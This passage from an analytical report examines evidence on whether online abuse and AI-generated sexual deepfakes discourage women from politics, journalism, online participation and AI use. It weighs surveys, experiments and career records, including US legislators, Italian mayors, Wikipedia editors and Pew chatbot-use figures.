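It is hard to say how likely such a shift is. The team distributed both surveys in similar ways, which suggests that the kind of woman who answered did not change very much. But it also invited back participants from 2020 who had agreed to help with future research, and women who return to this subject after five years may be more troubled by it than most. Journalists who had left the profession because of abuse would be harder to reach, and their absence would make the 2025 figure too low. The returning participants also violate the test's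 assumption that the two samples are independent, but this is a smaller problem because chance differences are usually smaller when some of the same people answer twice.

The share of women journalists who had experienced online violence rose from 73 to 75 per cent between the two surveys, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the share who had gone to the police doubled from 11 to 22 per cent, and the share who had suffered offline abuse that they linked to online violence rose from 20 to 42 per cent. Abuse may have become more severe without reaching many more women, or the second survey may have attracted more women with severe experiences. The team could begin to separate these explanations if it can match the answers of women who took part both times. Even a real rise in severity would not be evidence about AI in particular, and the team also points to growing authoritarianism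 and organised misogyny.

Later accounts omit these qualifications. Columbia Journalism Review's *How Big Tech unleashed a new wave of misogyny against journalists* describes two studies of human rights defenders, activists and journalists, both done for UN Women, and quotes Posetti as saying she surveyed "this group" in 2020 and repeated the survey five years later. But UNESCO published the first study, which covered only journalists, and the second brief describes the two sets of respondents as different samples.

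### Candidates and councillors in Australia

Elected politicians and candidates influence the rules for AI more directly than most journalists do. *A Threat to Gender Equity and Democratic Representation* presents a survey of Australian women who hold office, are running for it, or are considering it. Women for Election, which campaigns for more women in politics, found that 89 per cent had experienced online abuse or intimidation and that 82 per cent had changed their behaviour because of it. The survey had 110 respondents, about half of them in elected posts, according to Women's Agenda's *Women silenced* (2026). Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

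The 82 per cent covers very different kinds of change. Woods reports in *Women for Election survey reveals nine out of ten female politicians* that 58 per cent of the women limited their use of social media, 36 per cent increased their security, and 34 per cent took time away from public life or campaigning. A councillor who buys better locks and stands again has changed her behaviour without withdrawing. Time away is closer to withdrawal, but the 34 per cent figure doesn't distinguish a weekend from a year.

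The figure for AI is even harder to interpret. About 65 per cent had "experienced or witnessed" AI-generated abuse, which could include both women who had been targeted and women who had once seen a deepfake of a famous politician. Indirect exposure may well frighten people, but researchers can test this only if they record it separately from direct abuse.

Half of the respondents said that abuse had made them question whether to run again. One of them was Helen Blackburn, the mayor of Bundaberg in Queensland. After she announced the council's budget, someone used AI to make a parody series about her in the style of the cartoon *South Park*. One episode included the Grim Reaper, and commenters hoped that she would die or talked about shooting her. Blackburn told Woods that she had thought about resigning, but she was still mayor at the time. Her case also shows that AI abuse of women politicians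 is not always sexual. Doubts like hers are a real harm, but only election records can establish how many politicians who have them eventually leave.

Respondents agreed most in their beliefs about other women, with some 94 per cent thinking that online abuse discourages capable women from entering politics. This opinion about people outside the survey should count for less than what respondents reported about themselves, though they may be right, and many of them will know women who decided against entering politics.

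### Men and women asked the same questions

Unlike the UN Women briefs, the University of Basel's *Online abuse pushes women out of politics* (2025) compares women with men. It describes a survey of young people in the youth wings of all the major Swiss parties, where many political careers begin. Men and women reported online attacks about equally often, but the women were much more likely to receive sexist or sexualised comments, such as claims that they were incompetent because of their sex. Women were also much more likely to say that attacks had hindered their political work or led them to withdraw.

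If this is right, counts of hostile messages are a poor guide to the chilling effect, because two people can receive the same number of attacks and react differently when the attacks themselves differ. The probability of an attack (p) would be the same for both sexes, but the harm it does (c) would be larger for women. A fake nude would probably widen that difference, but the Basel team did not study AI abuse. Alternatively, young men may be as discouraged as young women but less willing to admit it, and a questionnaire can't easily rule that out.

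The sample is also small, at 175 people with a rather low participation rate, according to Bluewin's *Online hate drives young women out of politics*. The researchers consider it representative of the youth parties' ideological make-up, but not necessarily of their gender balance. Because they surveyed party members, they missed anyone who had already left a party because of abuse, so the true loss could be larger than their results suggest.

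Many of the young women said they now thought longer before posting, or avoided political statements altogether. Thinking longer before posting fits Penney's conformity theory, which holds that people affected by a chilling effect may keep talking but say blander things.

Abuse may deter some women before they participate at all. ACES's *New report Zahra Runderkamp and Judith de Jong* (2024) summarises Dutch research on young women who witness violence against women politicians, online and offline. Runderkamp and de Jong conclude that this violence deters women who are only considering a political career.

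In Germany, the Technical University of Munich and HateAid, an organisation that supports targets of online abuse, studied politically active women and men. HateAid's *Under attack & abandoned* (2025) reports that they feel insecure and left alone. Like the Swiss and Australian studies, this one covers people already involved in politics. There is much less evidence from representative samples of ordinary adults, which would have to include the people most likely to rate chatbot answers or respond to a consultation.

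### Hiding one's face

Among these surveys, *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) has the best sample. The communications firm Burson surveyed 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025 for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media and technology. Burson recruited the teenagers through parents who had signed up to commercial survey panels, and weighted the results to match census figures for age, sex, race and region. The sample is not random, but it did not come through victims' organisations, so it is much less likely to exaggerate the number of people harmed by abuse.

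Two-thirds of the teenagers were at least somewhat worried that someone would depict them in a deepfake without their consent. Common Sense Media (2026) reports in a press release that 71 per cent of girls and 62 per cent of boys were worried. It also discloses that AI companies partly fund the institute behind the survey, which says it keeps full editorial control. The nine-point gap is small, given that almost everyone depicted in the deepfakes found by the audits of parliaments was a woman. Boys may be worrying more than their risk justifies, or the risk may be more evenly shared at school than in politics.

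Common Sense Media asked the 882 worried teenagers how their worry had affected what they did online. Its survey is more useful here than the UN Women survey because the answers concern deepfakes specifically. The right-hand column below converts the results into shares of all the teenagers, assuming that those who were not worried made no such changes.

| Change because of worry about deepfakes | Worried teenagers | All teenagers (approximate) |
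|---|---|---|
| More careful about the content of pictures and videos they post | 38% | 26% |
| Made social media accounts private | 30% | 20% |
| Post pictures and videos of themselves less often | 23% | 15% |
| Stopped posting pictures and videos of themselves | 14% | 9% |
| Deleted some or all of their accounts | 9% | 6% |

Mild precautions were much more common than leaving. Most of these precautions make it harder for a stranger to find a photograph but hardly affect what a teenager can say to friends. This fits the deterrence account of nudifiers. Even so, six per cent deleted an account over something that had not happened to most of them, which is a large number of people. The results are not broken down by sex, so they don't show whether girls withdrew more than boys.

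Worry about deepfakes does not seem to keep many young people away from AI. The Independent's *Teenagers increasingly concerned about AI being used to create photos of them* (2026) reports on a survey in which three in five young people feared that someone would use AI to make inappropriate images of them. Nearly all of those aged 8 to 17 were using AI, so most of those who were worried must have been using it too.

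Women in India have described similar precautions. In November 2025 Tattle (2025), an Indian group working on technology and online harm, announced *Make it Real*, a report written with the RATI Foundation in Mumbai. StopVAW's *India* (2025), drawing on a Guardian article, says that about 10 per cent of the cases reported to a nationwide helpline now involve AI-manipulated images, often for blackmail or public shaming. It adds that women are retreating from social media, avoiding being photographed, and replacing their profile pictures with illustrations.

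The 10 per cent is a share of requests for help, so it can't be converted into a share of Indian women. RATI Foundation's *Meri Trustline* explains that the helpline serves anyone facing online sexual abuse, cyberbullying or the sharing of private pictures without consent. Its callers already have a serious problem and know where to seek help. The mix of callers to a helpline can also differ considerably from the victims whom auditors find. At one British helpline, women make up 47 per cent of clients and men 36 per cent, with the rest unrecorded, according to Revenge Porn Helpline's *How intimate image abuse predominantly affects women in the UK* (2026).

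The Guardian's article said that fear of nudifiers was keeping Indian women off the internet. This may be literally true of some, but a woman who replaces her photograph with a drawing is still online and can still use a chatbot and rate its answers.

### What the tick-boxes leave out

The Irish broadcaster Gráinne Seoige stood for parliament in Galway West in the 2024 general election. During the campaign, people circulated an AI-generated pornographic image of her on WhatsApp. Elect Her's *Women politics and AI* reports that she tried to suppress what had happened and kept campaigning. She then spent two years recovering from the trauma and now campaigns for action against such images.

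A single survey records only one stage of a person's response to abuse. If Seoige had been surveyed during the election, she would have counted as a candidate who had not withdrawn, but most of the harm to her came after the campaign. A year later she might have reported serious harm, and today she would look like an example of mobilisation. She has also warned that the technology could deter other women from entering public life, but her case provides no estimate of how many.

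Some people withdraw from places that the surveys don't ask about. In *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, Fowler recounts a Wall Street Journal report about a student in Iowa. Boys at her school used an "undressing" website to make fakes of about 50 classmates, including her. She found the boys' glances in the hallways so disturbing that she eventually switched to online schooling. Common Sense Media asked about changes in online behaviour, so a girl who had left her school building like this could have truthfully answered that she had changed nothing.

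People can also stop doing some kinds of work without leaving their jobs. An environmental journalist in India told Posetti and colleagues that right-wing groups had branded her a traitor in thousands of WhatsApp messages, and that local activists had then confronted her relatives. She and her colleagues began to withdraw from investigative reporting. Her account doesn't mention AI. The 19 per cent who censor themselves at work could include both her and a columnist who occasionally softens a sentence. The public has no way of noticing when an investigation is never started.

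Another respondent, a journalist and community organiser, resigned in December 2023 because she could not cope with the pressure. She was living on rice porridge when she answered the survey. This may not have been a chilling effect in the strict sense, because she describes exhaustion and damage to her mental health rather than fear of what might happen next. About 24 per cent of the women in the sample had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression that they linked to online violence, and 13 per cent had been diagnosed with or treated for post-traumatic stress disorder. Explaining withdrawal only by deterrence would leave out women who were willing to face more abuse but had become too ill to continue.

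The police can add to the pressure to withdraw. A quarter of the women in the survey had reported online violence to the police. Of these, 24 per cent said that officers had made them feel responsible for protecting themselves by leaving social media, avoiding controversial subjects, moving into less visible jobs or taking leave. A woman who follows such advice may tell a survey that she withdrew because of abuse, though she might have stayed if the police had been more helpful.

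### Sexual, ethnic and religious minorities

The surveys contain little about whether minorities withdraw more than others. Only nine of the 874 people who completed the UN Women survey identified as non-binary. The first two briefs don't break down self-censorship by race, religion or sexual orientation, though the team plans a later publication analysing attacks that also involve these.

Common Sense Media surveyed 214 LGBTQ+ teenagers, of whom 46 per cent had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated, compared with 44 per cent of other teenagers. Among those who had seen it, LGBTQ+ teenagers were more likely to have come across it by accident. The published comparisons cover what teenagers saw, made and shared, but not whether LGBTQ+ teenagers worried more about deepfakes or deleted more accounts. The survey also included 66 transgender and genderqueer teenagers, a group the organisation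 considers too small for reliable comparisons.

Most of the material on caste and religion is interviews and journalism. eShe's *Girija Oak’s AI-morphed photos yet another example* (2025) describes a report based on conversations with Indian survivors from a range of castes, classes and tribes, including people with disabilities. The report concludes that abusers are turning technology against people who were already vulnerable. Population First (2026) presents reporting by Abdul Muqeet on digital attacks against Muslim women and Dalit women, who belong to castes long treated as untouchable. It interprets the attacks as organised attempts to punish dissent. These accounts make it plausible that some women face several kinds of hostility at once, but they can't establish how often such women withdraw, or whether they withdraw more often than other women.

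An overall average can hide the loss of a small group. If a minority makes up 2 per cent of the people who give feedback on a chatbot and half of them leave, the total falls by only one per cent. Few surveys would detect the change, yet the developer would have lost half its information about what that group wants.

### How far to trust the answers

Unlike records of behaviour, self-reports can reveal motives. Dominique O'Rourke, for example, could explain why she paused her posts on X. Hundreds of women say they held back because of abuse, and their answers are good evidence that the chilling effect exists.

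Surveys and testimony are much weaker evidence of the size of withdrawal than of its existence. A woman who says "I self-censor on social media" may have deleted one joke or stopped writing about abortion. She must also judge what she would have done without the abuse, which nobody can observe. People who know that a survey is about online violence may answer partly to register a protest, even when they are sincere about the harm.

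Reports of abuse do not always match counts of it. Women politicians often say that they receive worse abuse than men, but *Are Online Trolls Taking a Toll on Women’s Political Representation* (Jarman, 2026) notes that earlier counts of social media comments found similar rates of hostile content for both sexes. The Basel results suggest that the attacks differ in content rather than number, so the counts don't mean that the women are exaggerating.

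Other errors make self-reports understate withdrawal. People who have left a profession rarely receive surveys about it, and some targets find the subject too painful to discuss. People also can't report conforming if they don't notice it, as Kaminski and Witnov argued happens under surveillance. Researchers can't reliably tell from these surveys whether the upward or the downward errors are larger. They could learn more by questioning the same men and women several times, comparing their answers with what they posted, and including people who have since left.

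The published results also don't show whether abuse led anyone to rate fewer chatbot answers, ignore a consultation on AI or refuse a post in AI policy. The Australian survey comes closest to measuring such effects, because a woman who leaves a parliament or gives up a candidacy loses her chance to vote on AI laws. For preference data, the third link in the chain is still inferred from how people behave on social media, where the risks of being seen are quite different.

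## Experiments and records of behaviour

Experiments can show how people would have behaved without the abuse, which surveys can't. Researchers randomly assign people to see abuse or not, so any difference between the two groups beyond chance comes from the abuse. Records such as candidate lists and editing histories show what people did rather than what they remember or expect to do. Both kinds of evidence show much less withdrawal than surveys do, with some exceptions.

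### Seeing an explicit deepfake

*AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* reports an experiment in which 1,904 Americans saw a mock social media feed containing a picture of an invented politician, male for some participants and female for others. The picture was an explicit deepfake, a private image or a control image. People who saw the deepfake liked and trusted the politician less, thought less of their competence and leadership, and were less willing to vote for them. The damage was greater for the male politician, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

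The researchers found no evidence that seeing the fake reduced participants' own political ambition. This counts against a large, immediate effect of indirect exposure, but the study could have missed a smaller one. If half the participants were women and equal numbers saw each of the three kinds of picture, about 317 women saw the explicit fake and 317 saw the control image. With groups of that size, researchers would usually detect a drop in women's ambition only if it was at least a little over a fifth of a standard deviation.

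Most people also have little interest in running for office. *Why women don't aspire to run for office* (Nielsen, 2026) cites a Danish sample in which nearly 60 per cent had no interest in ever standing for election. A frightening picture can't reduce ambition that is already zero, so a null result among ordinary citizens may reveal little about the minority who might run. The politician in the American experiment was also fictional, and a fake of a woman whom participants knew or admired might affect them more.

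In the deterrence account, lost votes also make the harm more severe. Each fake reduced support for the male politician more, but women in the EU's national parliaments were nearly eighty times as likely as men to have a live fake, so their expected loss is larger unless a fake does almost eighty times as much damage to a man. A woman could also lose her seat because of a fake without being frightened at all. Her views would then be missing from governance input because voters rejected her, which isn't a chilling effect.

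AI may not make each fake more harmful. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, ran an experiment with 2,085 people, using fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation whether they were made with AI or conventional editing, while text-only fakes did not. On this evidence, generative AI raises the number of damaging fakes by making them cheaper to produce. Older research on faked images is therefore still relevant, though it is less clear that older research on hostile text is.

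### News of attacks on politicians

Far more people read about attacks on politicians than see a deepfake of a politician. Alizade and colleagues tested the effect of such news on 3,590 Germans, half of them women, in three surveys between July and December 2022. Everyone read a short text about the work of local politicians. The treatment group also read that crimes against these politicians were increasing, and saw a graph of the rise from 2019 to 2021. Respondents then rated how likely they were to run for the local council and to engage in local politics. In the first two surveys they could also click through to a page on how to become a candidate, which gave the researchers a small measure of behaviour in addition to the ratings.

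The main analysis covers people who rated their interest in politics at five or more out of seven. Among them, the news did not deter women more than men on any of the three measures. If anything, men became less willing to engage in local politics. The women had taken the news in, since they rated both candidacy and engagement as more dangerous after reading it, but they were as willing as before. Respondents who disliked risk reacted no more strongly than the rest. These results fit poorly with deterrence theory, which predicts that greater risk will put people off, especially cautious people.

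Only the third survey included people with little interest in politics. The news seemed to put off uninterested women more than interested ones, but the difference was statistically significant only for willingness to engage, and only at the 10 per cent level. Alizade and colleagues ran four such tests, comparing interested with uninterested people on two outcomes for each sex. If the news affected nobody and the tests were independent, at least one would still reach that level about a third of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence for a pipeline problem.

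Alizade and colleagues lacked reliable German figures, which is partly why the text did not mention that women are attacked more often than men. Their experiment therefore tests whether a more violent political climate puts women off, and is a weaker test of whether a woman withdraws when she learns that she in particular would be a target. They cite an experiment by Hadzic and Tavits with a different result, in which reminders of wartime violence reduced women's willingness to take part in politics more than men's.

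They also examined real candidacies, matching 4,886 party lists from 2,079 municipalities in five German states to police records of political crimes in the twelve months before the vote. The lists covered two successive local elections in each state. Women's share of the candidates did not fall after attacks on politicians, including severe ones. One of the six statistical models did show a drop, of about 1.7 percentage points, in municipalities with at least one political crime of any kind, a category that includes torn-down posters. But the share did not keep falling as such crimes became more numerous, and it seems unlikely that vandalised posters would deter women from standing when assaults did not.

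German local lists are a good place to look for withdrawal because parties struggle to fill them. About 68 per cent had fewer names than the longest list any party fielded in the same place, so a party could not easily find another woman to replace one who declined. But Alizade and colleagues measured women's share of the candidates. If attacks drove away equal proportions of women and men, the lists would get shorter and the share would stay the same. Their finding is good evidence that attacks did not widen the gap between the sexes, but it doesn't show that they deterred nobody.

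### Advice to a friend

Because so few citizens want to run for office, Nielsen measured what they think of running rather than whether they want to. In a nationally representative sample of 3,224 Danes, some read a news article in which a politician spoke out about online harassment, and a control group did not. Versions of the article varied the politician's gender and whether the abusive messages were sexualised. Respondents then imagined that a friend was considering standing for election and gave the friend advice.

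Women who had read the article were 6.6 percentage points more likely to advise the friend against it. They answered on a scale, so the figure may describe an average shift along it rather than six or seven extra women in every hundred. Men's advice did not change. In their own words, women also mentioned harassment or social media more often, by 18.2 percentage points. This second result is less informative because anyone who has just read about harassment is likely to think of it, and men also mentioned online harassment more often. Some men mentioned it only to tell the friend to ignore it.

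This is the clearest experimental sign that hearing about abuse affects women more than men. It also suggests an effect that measures of personal ambition would miss, because a woman who has no wish to enter politics can still talk a friend out of it. Nielsen did not observe real friends, so it is unknown how often people give such advice or how many take it.

The article made running for a council seem less appealing, but not serving on one. Nielsen suggests that people may see the campaign as the most dangerous period, or may expect elected politicians to get help with harassment. The article also did not lead women to rate social media comments as a stronger reason against running. Women in the control group already rated them a strong reason, at about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

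Sexualised abuse did no more damage than other abuse, although respondents judged it slightly more severe. This is surprising because people often assume that the sexual content drives women away. Nielsen suggests that ordinary harassment was already bad enough to produce the full effect. *Part of the Job?* (2024) reports that witnessing online intimidation does not easily deter British citizens from politics, but it finds some evidence that sexist comments discourage women, which points slightly the other way. Neither experiment used a fake nude, and reactions to reading a sexual insult are a poor guide to reactions to seeing a fake nude.

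Nielsen also held eight focus groups with 28 young women from the youth wings of Danish parties. Most found the treatment of women politicians discouraging, while a few said it made them angry and more determined. Several preferred to work inside the party organisation. One said she could influence a campaign from the background while somebody else took the blame and had their rubbish bin searched. In the Netherlands, de Jong and Runderkamp (2025) spoke to 37 women aged 18 to 35 who were considering a political career. Many expected violence and planned either to work behind the scenes or to limit what they showed of themselves on social media. Women of colour expected abuse that was both racist and sexist.

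The Dutch groups came from organisations that promote women in politics, and neither study can measure how common the preference is. But both describe an effect that a count of participants would miss. A woman who writes policy for a party instead of standing as its candidate has given up a visible role but may have as much influence over the rules for AI as before. However, she will find it harder to build a public profile, as the Dutch women pointed out.

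*The Gendered Cost of Politics* (Kjøller and Pedersen, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment in which candidates in Denmark's 2021 local elections chose between hypothetical positions whose features varied at random. According to Jarman's summary in *Toll of Trolls*, women were willing to give up about twice as much pay as men in return for less harassment. These women had already decided to run, so harassment made a political post less attractive to them without deterring them from seeking one.

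### Politicians who stood again

*Toll of Trolls* tests directly whether online abuse drives women out of office. Jarman collected about 14 million public tweets that mentioned members of the lower houses of US state legislatures between 2015 and 2023, and used language models to label whether each tweet was hostile and whether it was gendered. She measured how much hostility each legislator received in the six months before the deadline for entering the next election, and recorded whether the legislator ran for re-election, ran for a different office or left.

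Jarman had previously analysed a larger group of legislators over a shorter period. Women and men in that group received similar amounts of general hostility, but women received nearly twice as much hostility that referred to their sex. This difference was larger for more prominent legislators. Among the most prominent, a quarter of the hostile messages to women were gendered, compared with 15 per cent of those to men. In the data set covering the longer period, women also received one and a half times as much general hostility as men and a third as much support.

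Yet women left office less often. The percentages below come from Jarman's counts of decisions, with each legislator appearing once for each election.

| Decision | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Ran for re-election | 756 (70.6%) | 1,581 (67.9%) |
| Ran for a different office | 108 (10.1%) | 184 (7.9%) |
| Left | 207 (19.3%) | 562 (24.2%) |

The paper's percentages for women differ slightly from those given here because they don't match the counts beside them. Jarman also gives a total of 1,247 legislators, but the reported 370 women and 913 men add up to 1,283. Both errors need correcting, but neither is large enough to reverse the pattern. Twitter closed its research access partway through the collection, so the sample contains only legislators whose first names begin with A to I. That is unlikely to matter much, and Jarman found no notable differences in sex, party or race between them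 and the rest.

Jarman tested whether hostility changes these decisions differently for women and men, using a multinomial logit, a model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of choosing one option over another. Here it compares running for a different office with leaving, and running for re-election with leaving. For men, more general hostility went with lower odds of seeking a different office rather than leaving (a coefficient of −0.67). For women, it went with higher odds (a coefficient of 0.64, which is 1.31 higher than for men). Gendered hostility showed the same pattern, with coefficients of −0.60 for men and 1.99 for women.

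Most legislators, however, run for re-election, and the model shows no reliable difference between the sexes in that choice. The estimated differences were 2.16 for general hostility and −0.44 for gendered hostility, with standard errors of about 3.5. A standard error is how much an estimate typically varies by chance, so hostility could be much more likely to drive out women than men, or much less likely. Jarman's statement that women are less likely than men to leave in response to abuse is therefore based mainly on the small group who sought a different office, although she reports that a simpler model, comparing all who ran with all who left, gives the same result.

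The direction of cause is also uncertain. A state legislator preparing to run for Congress will probably speak more, make more enemies and attract more abuse in the months before the deadline, in which case ambition would produce the hostility. Jarman controls for the number of tweets mentioning each legislator, which removes some of this problem but not necessarily all of it. Her definition of hostility also includes a dismissive tone or a call for resignation. Politicians expect many such remarks, and counting them together with threats makes the effect of serious abuse harder to detect.

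In *Attacking Women or their Policies?*, Daniele, Dipoppa and Pulejo (2023) studied twelve years of threats and violence against Italian mayors, online and offline, recorded by the anti-mafia organisation Avviso Pubblico. They compared towns where a woman narrowly beat a man with towns where a man narrowly beat a woman. Very close results depend largely on luck, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be alike. Women who narrowly won were about three times as likely to be targets of an attack as men who narrowly won.

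In Italian local politics, women and men in general ran for office again at the same rate. But among mayors who had been attacked, women were 49 percentage points less likely than men to run again. If that figure is right, attacks account for the whole difference in how long women and men stay in local politics.

The gap between attacked women and attacked men in standing again is based on only 74 mayors, 45 of them women, and Daniele and colleagues urge caution. Attackers do not choose their targets at random, so the attacked women may have differed from the attacked men in other ways. About 55 per cent of the attacked men stood again, compared with 44 per cent of the men who were not attacked, which makes the gap look wider. In a later version of the paper, based on fourteen years of data, Daniele and colleagues still find that attacked women are less likely to seek re-election, but they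 say this points to a possible link with the shortage of women in politics.

The American and Italian results conflict less than they seem to. Attacked women in Italy did not resign early more often than attacked men, and they were no less likely to run for regional, national or European office, but they avoided another term as mayor in the same town. The American women who received more abuse also tended towards a different office. In both countries, the women appear to have been leaving an exposed position rather than politics as a whole. The attacks also differed in severity, since a hostile tweet may come from someone far away, while a mayor whose car is burnt out has to go on living near whoever did it.

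### Volunteers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors are a better guide than politicians to the people who rate chatbot answers, most of whom are private individuals. The editors are volunteers who contribute in small amounts and do not have to show their faces. In *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) analysed all 57 million comments left on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors in the six most active language editions. They used an automatic classifier to find toxic comments, meaning those that about eight readers in ten would consider toxic.

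They then counted the days on which an editor made at least one edit, in the 100 days before and the 100 days after a toxic comment. Activity tends to decline anyway, so they made the same calculation for similarly active editors who had received an ordinary comment, and subtracted one change from the other:

change due to toxicity = (after toxic − before toxic) − (after ordinary − before ordinary)

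Editors were active on fewer days in every edition. The average loss was 1.2 days on the English Wikipedia, 1.9 on the French and 0.3 on the Italian. More severe comments went with larger losses. An average loss of about one day in a hundred is small, but it combines many editors who carried on as before with some who never came back.

Newcomers were the most vulnerable. An editor who received a toxic comment after a first or second contribution was 1.8 times less likely to continue than one who did not. Nearly half of all editors of the English edition leave after a single contribution anyway, while fewer than one in a hundred leave after their hundredth, so a study of only experienced editors would cover the people least likely to leave.

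Smirnov and colleagues did not assign the comments at random, so an editor in the middle of a dispute may attract insults and also be discouraged by the dispute itself. Comparing editors with similar levels of activity doesn't solve that problem. They point out, though, that in a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedians, 20 per cent of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while, and 5 per cent said they had stopped altogether.

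The analysis isn't broken down by sex, and because the vast majority of Wikipedia's editors are men, it mainly shows that abuse makes men contribute less. Smirnov and colleagues cite other studies that suggest a greater effect on women, including one in which most of the women activists who attended editing workshops later gave up editing, mainly because of safety concerns.

The Wikipedia findings also apply less well to chatbot ratings than to public forums where people discuss a model's faults, or to open consultations that publish each response under the sender's name. Wikipedia editors attract toxic comments because other people can see and dislike their edits, but nobody sees who pressed the thumbs-down button on a chatbot's answer.

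### Women on X after January 2026

The Grok episode could provide a much better test of whether AI abuse has a chilling effect, because it began suddenly and took place on X, where posts are public. None of the experiments or records above covers women's posting on X after January 2026. Fontana and colleagues collected data from X that spring, but they counted requests to Grok and the pictures it made, not how much women posted.

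A researcher with access to the posts could compare those by women and men before and after late December 2025, when X introduced one-click image editing. If the tool deterred women, we would expect them to post fewer photographs of themselves but write about as much as before, since the tool needs a picture. We would also expect the number of photographs to recover somewhat after X restricted the tool in mid-January. A fall in posts of every kind, by men as well as women, would look more like a boycott. Counting posts can't show why anyone posted less, but these patterns would make some reasons more likely than others.

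### Why the records and the surveys disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The 41 per cent of women who told UN Women's researchers that they censored themselves on social media had not necessarily left their jobs. The difference is clear among US state legislators, whom researchers have studied through both surveys and career records. Jarman cites a survey by Ramachandran and colleagues in which women legislators who had been targets of abuse were more reluctant to use social media, give interviews and hold public events. The career records do not show legislators leaving in corresponding numbers. If a legislator cancels her open meetings because of abuse and then wins re-election, career data will not capture the effect.

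This explanation fits the Wikipedia study, which measured how much people contributed as well as whether they left, and found a decline. It also fits the Danish and Dutch focus groups, in which young women wanted influence without exposure. But it can't explain why Alizade and colleagues found no drop in interested women's willingness to engage in local politics, which covers far more than holding office.

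Jarman suggests another possibility, a selection effect in which women are deterred before they enter politics. Wikipedia's newcomers and job applicants both behave in ways consistent with this. Alizade and colleagues cite studies in which women were less likely to apply to workplaces with a higher risk of sexual harassment, even when the alternative paid less. This evidence is especially relevant to AI policy, which people enter more often by applying for jobs than by winning elections.

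Selection can't be the whole explanation either. Ordinary citizens have not been through any filter, and seeing an explicit deepfake did not measurably lower their ambition, though it may have been too low to fall. Studies of incumbents and of the general public both miss people who are close to deciding whether to enter. To find those who decide not to, researchers would have to follow groups such as students on public policy courses or local party members and record who applies.

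The experiments also expose participants to very little abuse. A participant reads one article or looks at one picture, then answers some questions. A woman with a real stalker may receive messages for months, at work and at home, and know that her colleagues have seen them. A single exposure is especially weak when people have already heard a lot about the subject. Denmark's prime minister had publicly shared examples of the abuse she receives before Nielsen ran her experiment. Bondeli (2024), in *Threats of Violence and Political Ambition*, surveyed 4,582 Americans and found that on average they overestimated the risk of threats and violence in politics, with women, queer and non-white people overestimating it most. If women are already more afraid than the facts justify, one more story will add little, and the control group will be nearly as deterred as the treatment group.

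An experiment of this kind measures the effect of one further exposure, which may be close to zero even when years of news have had a large total effect. Van Dijk and van Lit (2026), in *What political violence does to citizens*, argue that the muted results are still meaningful, and that researchers should now look for the conditions under which violence mobilises people or drives them away. Repeated exposure is an obvious condition to test, but subjecting volunteers to months of abuse would be unethical. A more acceptable experiment would correct people's exaggerated fears about the risk. If women's ambition rises as a result, fear was holding some of them back.

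Finally, almost all the records of behaviour date from before sexual fakes became cheap to make. The German elections took place between 2014 and 2021, the Wikipedia data end in 2022, and Jarman's tweets stop in 2023. They show how people respond to insults, threats and sometimes violence. Dan found that fake videos harm a politician when fake text does not, which is a reason to doubt that people will respond to images in the same way. The usual defences differ too. Groups that train candidates advise women to hand their social media accounts to staff, who can delete insults before the politician sees them but can't delete a fake nude from other people's phones.

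## Data on who uses AI

Usage figures are a better test of the claim that abuse keeps women away from AI tools than evidence about politicians and Wikipedia editors, because they directly cover the people who use chatbots. In the first years after ChatGPT's release, women used such tools much less than men. Most of that gap has since closed in the United States, during the same period that sexual fakes became cheap to make and common.

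### From eleven points to three

Early studies found a gender gap in generative AI use nearly everywhere. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis et al., 2024) reviewed 18 studies and found that women were about 20 per cent less likely than men to use the technology. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) cites similar results from individual countries. In one sample of American households, 50 per cent of men and 37 per cent of women had used generative AI, and in Denmark women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work.

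The American figures are now out of date. For *The gender gap in AI* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, about six weeks after the peak of the Grok episode. It found that 50 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women used chatbots, compared with 39 and 28 per cent in 2024. Women were therefore 6 per cent less likely than men to use a chatbot, down from 28 per cent less likely in 2024. Pew treats the two 2026 figures as equal, which is reasonable because chance alone would often produce a gap of two or three points in a survey of this size.

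Women's use rose by 19 points between the two Pew surveys, and men's by 11. A change in Pew's question may explain some of that difference but is unlikely to explain all eight points. In 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, so it would have missed anyone who used ChatGPT without knowing what a chatbot was. More of those people may have been women, who still report having heard less about chatbots than men do.

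Men are still more likely than women to use chatbots daily (27 per cent compared with 20 per cent). Among people who use chatbots at all, about 54 per cent of men and 43 per cent of women use them daily. Developers can learn from conversations and ratings, so a daily user may influence a model far more than someone who uses it once a month.

Men might use chatbots more often for reasons unrelated to abuse. Among people with jobs, 40 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women used them for work. Men were also more likely to find that chatbots helped their productivity (35 against 25 per cent) and to feel very or extremely confident using them (22 against 15 per cent). Abuse could still have an effect, since a woman disgusted by what people do with AI may also find less use for it. However, women were about as likely as men to make or edit images and videos with chatbots (23 against 24 per cent),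 even though image tools are the ones abusers misuse. Women were also slightly more likely to seek emotional support from a chatbot, which people who feared the technology would probably avoid.

Women now use AI about as widely as men but are more critical of it. In the same survey, 68 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 14 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men thought the pace was about right. A third of women expected AI to harm them personally over the next 20 years and 17 per cent expected it to benefit them, while men were almost evenly divided.

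These opinions could explain some of the gap in daily use even if fear of abuse played no part. They also somewhat support the fourth link in the chain, which requires the people who leave to hold different views from those who stay. Women and men differ in degree on the pace of AI, but most of both sexes think it is too fast.

### Guessing sex from first names

OpenAI's data cover many more people than Pew's but measure sex less directly. The company infers ChatGPT users' sex from their first names, using outside lists that show how often each name belongs to either sex. According to OpenAI's guide to the data, it keeps a name only if more than 95 per cent of the people who have it are of one sex. Maria would presumably count as feminine, while Alex would be excluded.

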